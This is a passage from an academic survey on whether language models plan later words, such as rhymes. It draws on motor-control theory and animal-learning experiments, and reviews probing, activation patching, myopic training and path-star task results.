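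Brozzo asks which motor representations have matching intentions. In an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod, participants moved a stylus to a target while watching a line on a screen that slightly misrepresented their path. They corrected for the distortion without realising it. Brozzo denies that they intended those corrections, because they were not aware of them and could not reason about them. But they did intend to reach towards the target, and the motor system also represents reaching. For intentions to move *thus*, she accepts the deferral answer.

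Burnston, in *Interface problems in the explanation of action* (2017), thinks that all these proposals give intentions too large a role. An intention to pick up a cup does not specify the grip, the force or the angle of approach. It biases the motor system towards a range of suitable movements, and perception and context determine the rest. For example, seeing a hammer tends to activate the usual grip, and people are slower when asked to use a different one. Burnston's view fits well with Bratman's idea of partial plans. It reduces the interface problem but does not remove it, because an intention must still bias the motor system towards the lever rather than the button.

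### Movements specified ahead of time

Brozzo reports two early arguments by the psychologist Karl Lashley that the brain specifies movements before making them. In 1917 Lashley described a patient who had lost all sensation in one leg. Even when blindfolded, the patient could bend his knee to a given angle or raise his foot to a given height. He could neither feel nor see the leg, so he was not simply adjusting it in response to sensation.

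Lashley's second argument, from 1951, concerns the order of rapid movements. A musician's fingers can make 16 strokes a second, or one about every 62 milliseconds. Brozzo takes this to be too fast for sensations from one stroke to affect the next, so the brain must have encoded their order beforehand. This is a strong objection to the idea that the feeling of each movement in a skilled sequence triggers the next. But two groups of neurons that took turns inhibiting each other could produce a trill, which only alternates between two keys, without any state that specified the later strokes.

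Typing is a better test because the order of the letters varies from word to word. Logan and Crump, whose study Shepherd describes, asked typists who averaged 68 words a minute to type four-letter words. When the typists had to type only one hand's letters, they became much slower and less accurate. This suggests that they normally retrieve a ready-made sequence for each word and cannot easily separate one hand's keystrokes from it. The result does not show whether the whole sequence is present before the first keystroke or unfolds once typing begins.

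David Rosenbaum's experiments on *end-state comfort* concern the outcome of a movement more directly. People will grip an object awkwardly if this lets them finish in a comfortable position. Someone about to fill an upside-down glass may pick it up with her thumb pointing down, so that her thumb points up once she has turned the glass over. Comfort at the start cannot explain her grip, because another grip would have been more comfortable then. Mylopoulos and Pacherie note that people also grasp the same cup differently depending on whether they want to drink from it or turn it upside down. The cup looks the same in both cases, so the difference in grip must come from some state of the person, as with the rider at the fork between Ghent and Bruges.

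### Control without a stored trajectory

Many models of movement assume that the brain first chooses a trajectory and then follows it. Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan pointed out that such models have difficulty explaining how people reach their goals reliably with movements that differ in detail every time. The movements vary more in details that do not affect the goal than in those that do, which would be puzzling if the brain were following one particular path instead of pursuing the goal itself.

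Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002), suggest that the brain instead approximates the best possible *feedback control law*, a rule that turns an estimate of the body's present state into a command. The best law keeps the expected total of two costs as low as possible:

expected cost = E Σₜ (xₜᵀQₜxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ)

Here xₜ lists quantities such as positions and velocities at time t, and uₜ lists the commands to the muscles. Q determines which errors matter for the task, and R determines how heavily effort is penalised. Corrections take effort, and they also add noise to the movement, which increases with the size of the command. The resulting control law is roughly uₜ = −Lₜx̂ₜ, where x̂ₜ is the current estimate of the state and Lₜ is a table of numbers calculated from the task, the body and the noise. The law does not include a list of positions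 for the hand to pass through.

One of their simulated tasks involves two points that start 20 centimetres apart and have to stop at the same place, wherever that is. Reducing the task to a single step without noise makes the law easy to calculate. Put the left point at a and the right point at b, and let the controller move them towards each other by u and v. The cost is

(b − a − u − v)² + r(u² + v²)

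The first term penalises the remaining gap, and r is the price of effort. The lowest cost comes from moving both points by the same amount:

u = v = (b − a)/(2 + r)

If r is 0.5, each point moves 8 centimetres, which leaves a gap of 4. If a jolt first pushes both points 5 centimetres to the right, the gap is still 20 centimetres, so the commands stay the same and the points end up 5 centimetres further right. If the jolt pushes only the left point, the gap shrinks to 15 centimetres and each point moves 6, so the right point helps to correct for a jolt to the left one. A controller following stored paths to a fixed meeting place would also have used effort to correct the first jolt, which did not matter because it left the gap unchanged.

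In Todorov and Jordan's full simulation, which included noise and a sensory delay of 50 milliseconds, the points always stopped close together, but where they met varied considerably. In another task, a point had to pass through two intermediate targets on the way to a third. Its path varied least at the intermediate targets, and varied even less at one of them when that target was smaller. Todorov and Jordan report that an experiment closely matched this prediction.

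Optimal feedback control needs no stored trajectory, but whether it needs an explicit representation of the goal depends on the task. In the example, the goal of meeting is represented only by the commands' dependence on b − a. The system could calculate the control law once, discard the cost function and still reach the goal, which would then be implicit in the dynamics. But Todorov and Jordan also simulated a task in which the midpoint between the two points had to be at zero, which requires commands that depend on a + b. Someone who can do either task on request needs a state that determines which control law she uses. If she can also reach for any cup on a table, her control law needs the position of the chosen cup as an input. Such a state specifies an outcome and helps select the movements that lead to it, so it is a plan even though it contains no trajectory.

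The law also leaves the details of a movement open until the last moment, because a chance disturbance may make a different route better. A language model could write verse in a similar way, keeping some rhyme for "grab it" possible throughout the line without specifying "rabbit" until the end.

### Preparation as a starting point

Another alternative comes from recordings in the motor cortex. Mark Churchland and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the activity of the whole population of neurons there behaves like a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next. Researchers had long assumed that the neurons' firing represents quantities such as the target's location, the limb's motion and muscle force, but *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) notes that this model cannot account for how much the activity varies across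 movements and contexts.

In experiments on motor planning, a monkey sees a target but has to wait for a signal before reaching. The activity of all the recorded neurons at a given moment can be represented as a point in a space with many dimensions. According to *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties of the cortical neural circuits for voluntary motor control in non-human primates* (2019), this point stays in a small region while the monkey waits, and the region differs between reaches. After the signal, the point leaves along a path that also depends on the reach. Its exact position when the signal appears correlates with how quickly the monkey responds. During the movement, part of the activity rotates in this space.

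*Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (2019) gives the equation behind the rotations as ẋ = Mx, where x is the population's activity, ẋ is its rate of change, and M is a matrix that makes the change always perpendicular to the present state. In two dimensions this means

ẋ₁ = −ωx₂ and ẋ₂ = ωx₁

The solution is a circle, x₁ = ρ cos(ωt + φ) and x₂ = ρ sin(ωt + φ). The circuit sets the speed of rotation, ω, which is the same for every reach, and the starting point sets the radius ρ and the phase φ. If the muscles responded to x₁, preparing a movement would mean putting the system at the right starting point and releasing it. The system would then produce the pattern of commands even though the pattern had not been stored anywhere.

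The rotations are controversial. As its title suggests, the 2019 analysis criticises the method that revealed them, and the 2024 paper attributes them to waves of activity travelling across the cortex. But preparation could still set a starting point even if the activity that follows does not trace perfect circles.

This account also does without a stored trajectory, and some researchers think it does without represented outcomes too. *Neuroscience of Behavior* (2025) reports that preparatory activity is tuned to several features of a movement, none of them consistently dominant, and that this tuning correlates only weakly with tuning around the time of the movement. It concludes that the activity sets initial conditions and does not directly encode the movement's parameters. But *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* (2019) found that macaques' preparatory states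 formed an orderly map of where the next reach would end and how fast it would go. These states also varied less in direction than in distance, as reaches do when the animal cannot see its hand.

The two descriptions are compatible, because an initial condition that determines where the hand will go may also specify an outcome. It probably specifies more than the endpoint. Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, trained monkeys to reach while a force field disturbed some of their movements, and changes in preparatory activity tracked what the animals learned. A state that specified only the endpoint would not have needed to change when the monkeys learned to use new forces to reach the same target.

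*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021) combines the two rival accounts in one model. It treats preparation as feedback control, in which the cortex adjusts its own activity until the movement that would follow has a low expected cost. To do this, the cortex may have to predict the consequences of moving from its present state. A future outcome therefore helps shape the activity before the movement starts, and the dynamics then carry the movement out.

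### Telling a represented outcome from a well-tuned law

Smooth correction towards a goal is poor evidence that the outcome is represented, because an optimal control law would also produce it. End-state comfort is also weaker evidence than it seems. The best law optimises the whole movement, including its end, so it would produce an awkward grip at the start if that avoided an awkward posture at the end. A person could have learned such a law from years of handling glasses.

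Better evidence would come from giving people different goals in identical surroundings, as with the cup that they may drink from or turn over. If their grip depended only on the cup and the position of the hand, it would be the same both times. A difference in grip could still come from a simple switch between two practised routines, so the next step would be to keep the goal the same and change the movement needed to achieve it. When a person swaps ordinary pliers for reverse ones, which grip as the hand opens, a state that specifies grasping could stay the same, but a routine tuned to closing the hand would have to change.

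The most direct test is to alter the suspected state while keeping the target and the body unchanged. If the state specifies the outcome, the right alteration should send the hand to a different target, with a grip and direction that suit that target from early in the movement. If the alteration only delays the movement or makes it clumsy, the movement depends on the state, but the state may not specify where the movement ends. The monkey recordings are correlational, so they do not provide this test. The rotation experiments come closer, but they changed people's aims through instructions, which may have changed much else in the brain.

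## Stating the plan hypothesis and its rivals

The claim that a language model plans its rhymes can survive almost any result unless someone ties it to a particular state and a particular prediction. For the carrot couplet, the prediction would be that swapping "habit" for "rabbit" in the state at the line break changes both the ending and the words leading up to it. The new words should also lead to "habit" better than the old ones did. If b is the original wording between the line break and the last word, and b′ is the wording after the change, this last prediction is

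P("habit" | b′) > P("habit" | b)

The hypothesis fails if the ending stays the same, or if only the ending changes. The researcher may have picked the wrong layer or altered the state too weakly, so a failure counts only against a plan at that place.

### Three definitions of planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions. The model must have a representation of a later word or concept t that

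1. causes it to write t at position n + k, where n is the length of the input and k is greater than 1 (forward planning);
2. causes it to write a context that *licenses* t, meaning one in which t fits (backward planning).

Their example of a state that meets only the first condition comes from the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so the representation of "Austin" probably plays no part in choosing "is".

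Nainani and colleagues define planning in terms of features. Let yₙ be the token the model is about to write, yₘ a later token, and t a position before both, so that t < n < m. A feature f in layer l has a direction W[f], and U is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The feature has *future-token encoding* if

yₘ is among the K highest-scoring tokens in U·W[f]

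It has *precursor influence* if subtracting some multiple of its direction, so that x(t, l) becomes x(t, l) − αW[f], leads the model to write a new text y′ in which

- y′ₙ ≠ yₙ
- y′ⱼ ≠ yⱼ for at least one j between n and m
- yₘ no longer appears.

The model is planning for yₘ if a single feature meets both criteria. It can be planning at one point in the writing and not at another. For example, if a line would begin with "His" no matter how it ended, the model could count as planning for "rabbit" when it writes "like" but not when it writes "His".

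Maar and colleagues call planning *successful* when early representations help cause the goal word and the words in between make that goal more likely. The goal can be a whole family of rhymes. To test whether the words in between have this effect, they take a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", remove its last word and the preceding line, and let the model complete it again. If the model produces words rhyming with "trick" more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes, the remaining words must favour that rhyme.

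### Where the definitions disagree

All three definitions exclude the Texas example, but they give different results in other cases. Hanna and Ameisen give models the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue "an accountant". They count it as planning if a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an", and Maar and colleagues treat articles the same way. Taken literally, Nainani and colleagues' definition excludes this case, because the second part of precursor influence needs an intermediate token to change, and there is none between "an" and "accountant". They probably did not intend this, since they say their criteria work at any distance of one token or more.

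Researchers disagree more seriously about what a plan has to specify. If the state at the line break specifies only a sound for the line to end on, Maar and colleagues would count it as a plan for a rhyme family, and Hanna and Ameisen look for plans in features of this kind. Nainani and colleagues require a plan to specify a particular later token. When Gemma-2-2B ended its carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit", they found features for sounds and for compulsion, but they classified the ending as improvisation because features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step.

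The definitions also differ in how they treat the words leading up to the planned one. If suppressing a "rabbit" feature produced a sensible new line with a new ending, but the old wording would have suited that ending equally well, the result would meet Nainani and colleagues' criteria but fail the other two definitions. Those two can also lead to different conclusions, because they test differently whether the wording fits the ending. Hanna and Ameisen found forward but not backward planning in couplets by Qwen-3 models, while Maar and colleagues reported both in every model they tested, including Qwen-3 models.

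Finally, the later word may already be in the prompt. One of Hanna and Ameisen's prompts begins "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away", and the model should finish with "is 1". Hanna and Ameisen would count a feature for "1" as a planning feature if it promotes "is". Nainani and colleagues would label the case "can't say", because the feature may only reflect attention to the "1" in the prompt. They also use this label when an intervention reduces the output to nonsense.

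A plan can specify a rhyme sound, so requiring it to specify a single word is too strict. The requirement of fit is worth keeping, because almost any large disturbance early in a line will change the words that follow.

### Rival explanations

The simplest rival is improvisation, and one variant is hard to rule out. The model may write most of the second line freely and then, near the end, attend to "grab it" to retrieve the rhyme sound. Changing the sound stored at the end of the first line would then change the rhyme, even though that sound had not influenced the middle of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen describe roughly this process in Qwen-3.

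A later word can also be predictable without being a goal. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could probably read many future numbers from a model that is writing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model needs only the last number and the rule to continue. In other cases, as with "Austin", a model computes something early because it will be useful later. Researchers call this pre-caching when training has favoured the early computation because it helps later predictions.

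The last rival explanation is a trained habit. If "in the middle of the night" appears often in a model's training text, the model may produce the whole phrase automatically once the context triggers it. The early words suit "night" because they often came before it in training.

| Explanation | Is the later word decodable early? | Does changing the early state change the ending? | Does it change the words between? | Do those words fit the new ending better? |
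|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improvisation | Only as far as the text so far makes it guessable | No | No | No |
| Looking back at the constraint | The sound is, but the word need not be | Yes, if the change alters the stored sound | Little or not at all | No |
| Predictable sequence | Yes | Only if it alters the rule | Only if it alters the rule | Yes, because the ending follows from them |
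| Early information with no goal | Yes | Yes | Only by accident | No |
| Trained habit | Often | Yes, if it sets off another routine | Yes | Only if the new routine has that ending |

The fourth question eliminates most of the rivals, but a sequence or a habit can sometimes pass all four. To test for a sequence, a researcher can change the early state and then restore the original numbers by hand. If the model is only continuing the sequence, the next number will follow from the restored ones, whereas a plan for a different ending would still push the output towards that ending. To test for a habit, the researcher can choose an ending that no stock phrase leads to. A model that plans may still produce words that lead to that ending, which a model relying on habit would not.

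### What behaviour alone can show

A model's behaviour can be evidence against planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that small Qwen-3 models wrote things like "there are 1 dog" when stating how many animals were left. The models could compute the number when they reached it, but they did not use it to choose the verb before it. A correct "is" is less informative, because it could come from a plan or from a familiar phrase.

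Animal psychologists separate goals from habits with a procedure called *outcome devaluation*. In experiments by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then made the food unappealing by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. Afterwards they let the rats press the lever but gave them no food, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant. A rat that presses to get the food should press less straight away, while one that presses out of habit should carry on. Moderately trained rats pressed less, but Adams found that much longer training could remove this effect.

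One could devalue an ending by telling a language model not to use "rabbit", then check whether the start of the line changes too. But the instruction changes the prompt, and the model may have learned a different routine for prompts like that. Suppressing "rabbit" inside the model leaves the prompt unchanged.

Passing a devaluation test does not require planning a route either. In 1993 Peter Dayan described the *successor representation*, a learned table of how often each situation tends to lead to each other one:

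M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′)], starting from s

The sum counts future visits to s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later visits less weight. The value of being in s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in s′ and the sum runs over all situations.

Suppose a left door opens onto a passage to room A, where the food is worth 10, and a right door onto a passage to room B, where it is worth 5. Each room is two steps from its door, so with γ = 0.9 the left door is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the right door 4.05. If the food in room A spoils, R falls to zero there and the left door immediately becomes worthless. An animal using the table would switch to the right door, as a planner would.

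Now suppose the food stays good, but the experimenters swap the ends of the passages and show the animal the change by placing it in the passages, beyond the doors. A planner can combine this new information with what it knows about the doors and go right to reach room A. The table entries for the doors are out of date, so an animal that relies on them still goes left. In a 2017 study by Ida Momennejad and colleagues, people given similar tasks adapted better to changed rewards than to changed connections, which suggests that they relied partly on stored predictions. A language model could likewise hold a learned summary of where a line tends to lead without working out how to get there.

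### The path-star task

A stored summary of old routes is no help if every problem has a new map. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task of this kind. Several paths of equal length lead away from a central node, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example. Its connections reach the model in random order, for instance:

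5→10, 8→2, 4→9, 1→3, 2→7, 4→5, 9→1, 4→8, 10→6

The start node is 4 and the goal is 7. Node 4 leads to 8, 5 and 9, and nothing about these three shows which one is on the route to 7. Working backwards from 7 gives the route 4 8 2 7, because only 2 leads to 7 and only 8 leads to 2. The node labels are random and change between examples, so the model cannot memorise the route.

Models trained to predict the next token did badly on this. During training, the model receives the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, a method called *teacher-forcing*. It can predict 2 by finding the only connection that leads out of 8, the token it has just received, and it can predict 7 from 2 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

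The cheat fails only for the first node after the start. A model that guesses among 8, 5 and 9 and cheats on the rest has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, all from that one guess. To improve, it would have to find a chain of operations that traces the path back from the goal. If one operation is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so training gives little credit for a partial solution. With |C| candidate operations at each of l steps, there are |C|ˡ possible chains. With ten candidates, three steps give 1,000 chains and ten steps give ten billion. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) compares the problem to learning parity (deciding whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones) and concludes that, once a model has perfected the cheat, finding the right path is at least as hard as learning parity.

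Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data perfectly but solved new graphs at about the chance rate, which is 1/d for a graph with d paths. When given a wrong first node, they nearly always followed that path to its end, as a model using the cheat would. Models trained to write the path in reverse did much better, because each node then has only one possible predecessor. Hiding the earlier parts of the answer during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph, worked on some of the easier graphs.

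Frydenlund reproduced the failure and found that it persisted when the model had to predict only the first node, so the cheat does not directly cause it. The first node alone gives the model too little to learn from, and the random order of the connections makes this worse. When Frydenlund kept each path's connections together and put the question before the graph, the models learned the task in every trial, on graphs with two to five paths. Putting the question first did not help when the connections were still scrambled.

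Other researchers have changed what the model has to predict. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used graphs with two paths of five nodes. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. In a simplified two-layer model, the first layer learned to attend to the goal and the second to find the node before it. The researchers also tried trees that branch at every node, where the cheat is impossible. Next-token training began to work there, but predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings, so the cheat cannot fully explain the difference between the two methods. Predicting several tokens also has limits. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), this method failed on graphs with five paths of length five, while a model trained to predict the order in which tokens would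 appear solved them perfectly.

Next-token training sometimes succeeds. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to give only the first node, with no written reasoning. A small transformer learned to look ahead three steps, as in Frydenlund's example, but not four, which agrees with Frydenlund's experiments on four-step paths. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from a few examples in its prompt. The standard was lenient, since Xu and colleagues counted a depth as reached if a model beat chance with at least one number of paths. Models could evidently carry out longer searches than they could discover in training. Those trained on five-step problems solved some eight-step ones, but those trained directly on eight-step problems learned nothing.

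*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that memorise a single huge graph instead of reading a new one each time. After next-token training, the models found paths to goals even when they had never seen the full route. The similarity between their representations of the nodes reflected distance in the graph, which reduced the search to a single step. This is close to a successor representation. A model can therefore choose the right first node without tracing the path at inference time.

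The path-star results show that predicting one token at a time can discourage look-ahead without making it impossible. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary text has a similar effect, because when a model in training fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", the text still supplies the correct "an", and the model can then predict "accountant" from there.

### Choosing a test case

Success on a new path-star graph is good evidence of look-ahead, but the task is poorly suited to detecting a planned word. The prompt already contains the goal node, so finding that node in the activations would not show that the model had chosen it. A better test would require the model to supply the later word itself.

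Researchers also have to know which word to look for and roughly where it will appear. This rules out most prose, since a story could end in many ways. Maar and colleagues chose rhymes and answers to questions because general rules determine what kind of word is needed and where, but the words immediately before it do not determine which word it will be.

The later word also has to constrain the earlier ones. Grammar can make this constraint strict. In Spanish, a model asked to name the sea animal with eight tentacles has to write "el" before "pulpo", and in English "accountant" requires "an". But here the constraint reaches only one word back, and a critic could say that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left". A planned rhyme can be a whole line away, but it constrains the earlier words more loosely.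 "And then he saw the" could lead to almost any noun, so a model that had settled on "rabbit" might have no reason to change those words. This requirement is therefore a weaker test for couplets than for articles, and a negative result is less conclusive.

The carrot couplet only narrowly meets the condition that the planned word be absent from the prompt. "Carrot" suggests rabbits, and "had to grab it" suggests a habit, so the model could reach either ending from the first line without a plan. An ending that the first line does not suggest would be a stricter test, particularly if the researcher introduces it by changing only the model's state at the line break.

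## Reading later words from earlier activations

To find where in a model they could swap "habit" for "rabbit", researchers usually start by training a probe to predict a later word from earlier activations. If the probe predicts well, those activations might contain a plan, but the word could also be predictable for other reasons.

### How to train a probe

For couplets like the carrot one, the procedure could go like this:

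1. Choose a position, a layer and a target, such as the line break, layer 14 and the last word of the second line.
2. Give the model many first lines. For each one, save the hidden state at the line break and let the model write the second line. The correct answer for the probe is the word that the model itself wrote, not the word that a human poet would have chosen.
3. Divide the couplets into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Keep near copies of a first line in the same set, or the probe can succeed by recognising them.
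4. Train the probe on the first set, use the second to choose between layers and settings, and report the score on the third.
5. Compare that score with how well someone could predict the word without the activations.

The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, which in GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, is a list of 4,096 numbers. W has a row of weights for each possible ending, and b adds a fixed amount to each ending's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If "rabbit" scores 2, "habit" scores 1, and all other endings, treated as one option, score 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts W and b to give high probability to the words that the model wrote, and leaves the model unchanged. Some researchers add a hidden layer to the probe,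 which lets it detect more complicated patterns but also makes it more able to compute the answer itself.

### Subtracting what the prompt gives away

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 first lines that rhyme with "grab it" and keeps 200 for the test. In the test set, the model ends 120 of its second lines with "habit", 60 with "rabbit" and 20 with something else. The probe predicts the right category for 168 of the 200.

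| Method of prediction | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy | Lead of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing among the three categories | about 67 | 33% | 51 points |
| Always answering "habit" | 120 | 60% | 24 points |
| A classifier that sees only the words of the first line | 156 | 78% | 6 points |
| The probe | 168 | 84% | |

The classifier does well because first lines about carrots and gardens tend to lead to rabbits. The probe was right on only 12 more lines than the classifier. If the probe alone was right on 20 lines and the classifier alone on 8, the standard error of that lead is √28, or about 5 lines, so the true lead could be from about 1 to 11 percentage points.

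Even a secure lead of 6 points would not show that the model had chosen a word. The model computes the hidden state at the line break from the prompt, so the state cannot add any information about the ending that the prompt lacks. If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the whole second line, and a perfect text classifier could predict its last word from the prompt without error. A probe that beats an ordinary text classifier shows that the model has put some information into a form that is easier to read. This is close to what Kirsh meant by explicit information, but the information might be about the line's subject rather than its last word.

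A probe can also learn the task itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019, in which the researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The model has no reason to encode random labels, so a probe that does well must have learned to recognise the words and memorised their labels. For couplets, one could pair each word that closes a first line with a random ending, such as "table" for every line that closes with "sky". If the probe learns these pairs as easily as the real ones, its original score is weak evidence about the model. Testing the probe on first lines whose closing words never appeared in training also guards against memorisation.

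### Future Lens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examines how much one hidden state in GPT-J-6B reveals about the tokens after the next one. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to lead to "New", and it may also contain information about "York".

"Future Lens" tested two linear methods. One predicted the later token directly, and the other predicted the later hidden state, which GPT-J's own output step then turned into a token. The paper also transplanted the hidden state into a run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to explain something, and examined what the model wrote next. The most successful version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to make the transplanted state as informative as possible.

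This learned prompt recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time at the best layer, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based only on counts of adjacent tokens. When the token at the chosen position was at least four characters long, the learned prompt's accuracy was 52.1% at layer 14, compared with about 24% for the linear methods. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers for later tokens and at the end of the network for the next token. The learned prompt's accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Names that span several tokens were no easier to predict than other text.

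The comparison exaggerates the evidence for look-ahead. Pal and colleagues only used positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. They also trained the learned prompt with the correct intermediate tokens in place, so some of its success may come from GPT-J's knowledge of what usually follows "New". The count of adjacent tokens used for comparison ignores nearly everything in the prompt, which averaged over 500 tokens. The experiment shows that a single state often carries information about several coming tokens, but not that "York" influenced the choice of "New". Pal and colleagues did not call what they found planning.

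### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training could lead a model's earlier activations to carry information about later words in two ways, which *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tries to distinguish. In pre-caching, the model computes something early because it will be useful at later positions. Under what the paper calls the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later. A probe cannot distinguish the two, because the information is present in both cases.

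Wu and colleagues therefore changed the training. A network learns by following the gradient, which describes how a small change in its weights would change its loss. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j and θᵢ the weights as the model uses them at position i. The gradient has two parts:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each position to improve both that position's prediction and later ones. *Myopic training* ignores the effect on later predictions. A myopic model can still use attention to read earlier hidden states, but training never rewards an earlier position for computing something that only later positions need. Wu and colleagues call the resulting increase in loss the *myopia gap*.

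They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ Σᵢ₌₁¹⁰ sin(10xₙ₋ᵢ) + (1 − zₙ)xₙ

When the switch is 0, the model repeats xₙ. When it is 1, the model has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sines and add them up. A two-layer transformer can do this easily if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds them up later. Otherwise it has to compute ten sines at once in its last layer.

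Models with ordinary training learned to prepare the sines, even when p was 0.01 and about 90% of the sines went unused (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Their normalised error was 0.096, while myopic models had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes confirmed that the first layer had computed the sine of the current number but not those of earlier ones. This is a good use of a linear probe because x and sin(10x) have almost no correlation, so the probe could not have derived the sine from x on its own.

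In ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from context. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there were few earlier positions that could have pre-cached anything, but did worse later on.

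Wu and colleagues found that the gap grew with size in Pythia, a family of open models, which they tested at up to 2.8 billion parameters. But they continued training models that were already fully trained, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of unlearning existing pre-caching. Their passages were also too short to reveal much about preparation over long distances.

The pre-caching and breadcrumbs hypotheses both differ from the plan hypothesis. A sine value stored for later use is not a plan, because it does not specify an outcome. A plan can, however, be a breadcrumb. A state that represents "accountant" and makes the model write "an" improves the next prediction, so even myopic training could produce it. The small gap in GPT-2 is therefore compatible with plans of this kind. A state that represents "rabbit" at the line break would be more likely to require pre-caching, because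 a model can usually predict the first word of the second line without knowing the last.

### Predicting a whole answer from its prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict six features of an entire answer before the model had written any of it: the answer's length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether the model would answer a question correctly, and whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts. They trained probes with one hidden layer on eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and held out a fifth of the data for testing.

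The probes did better than chance on every feature. For models fine-tuned to follow instructions, the predicted lengths and numbers of steps also correlated strongly with the real ones. The probes still worked, though less accurately, on other sets of prompts for the same task. Within each model family, larger models gave better results. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan at least part of their answer as soon as they have read the prompt.

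They balanced the categories, so a probe gains nothing by always guessing the most common animal. But a probe can still beat chance by using information the prompt gives about the answer, even if the model has no plan. A teacher can estimate how many steps a maths problem will take without having planned a solution. Similarly, a model's activations can reflect that a question is hard without containing a plan to answer it wrongly. A probe that also works on a second set of problems could still be relying on difficulty, because hard problems can be recognised there too.

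Dong and colleagues also found that probe accuracy was high at the start of an answer, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model first forms an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the larger picture. But they reused their already trained probes at these later positions, so the drop could simply mean that the model represents the information differently there. When they asked models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions, so the models were evidently not using all of the decodable information to make them.

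Dong and colleagues left open whether the states they decoded influence the answer. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked for a next sentence introducing an animal, and kept the stories with the four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B, one of Dong and colleagues' models, Hanna and Ameisen's probes reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, similar to the original result. F1 combines how often a probe's answers are right with how many cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Scores varied more among the Qwen-3 models, where the best was around 0.6.

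Hanna and Ameisen then paired prompts that had led to different animals. They patched the activations at the last token, in every layer, from the first prompt into the second. If these activations had determined the animal, the second story should have featured the first story's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and usually the animal did not change. They also note that the words before the animal rarely lead up to that animal in particular. In one story "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious.

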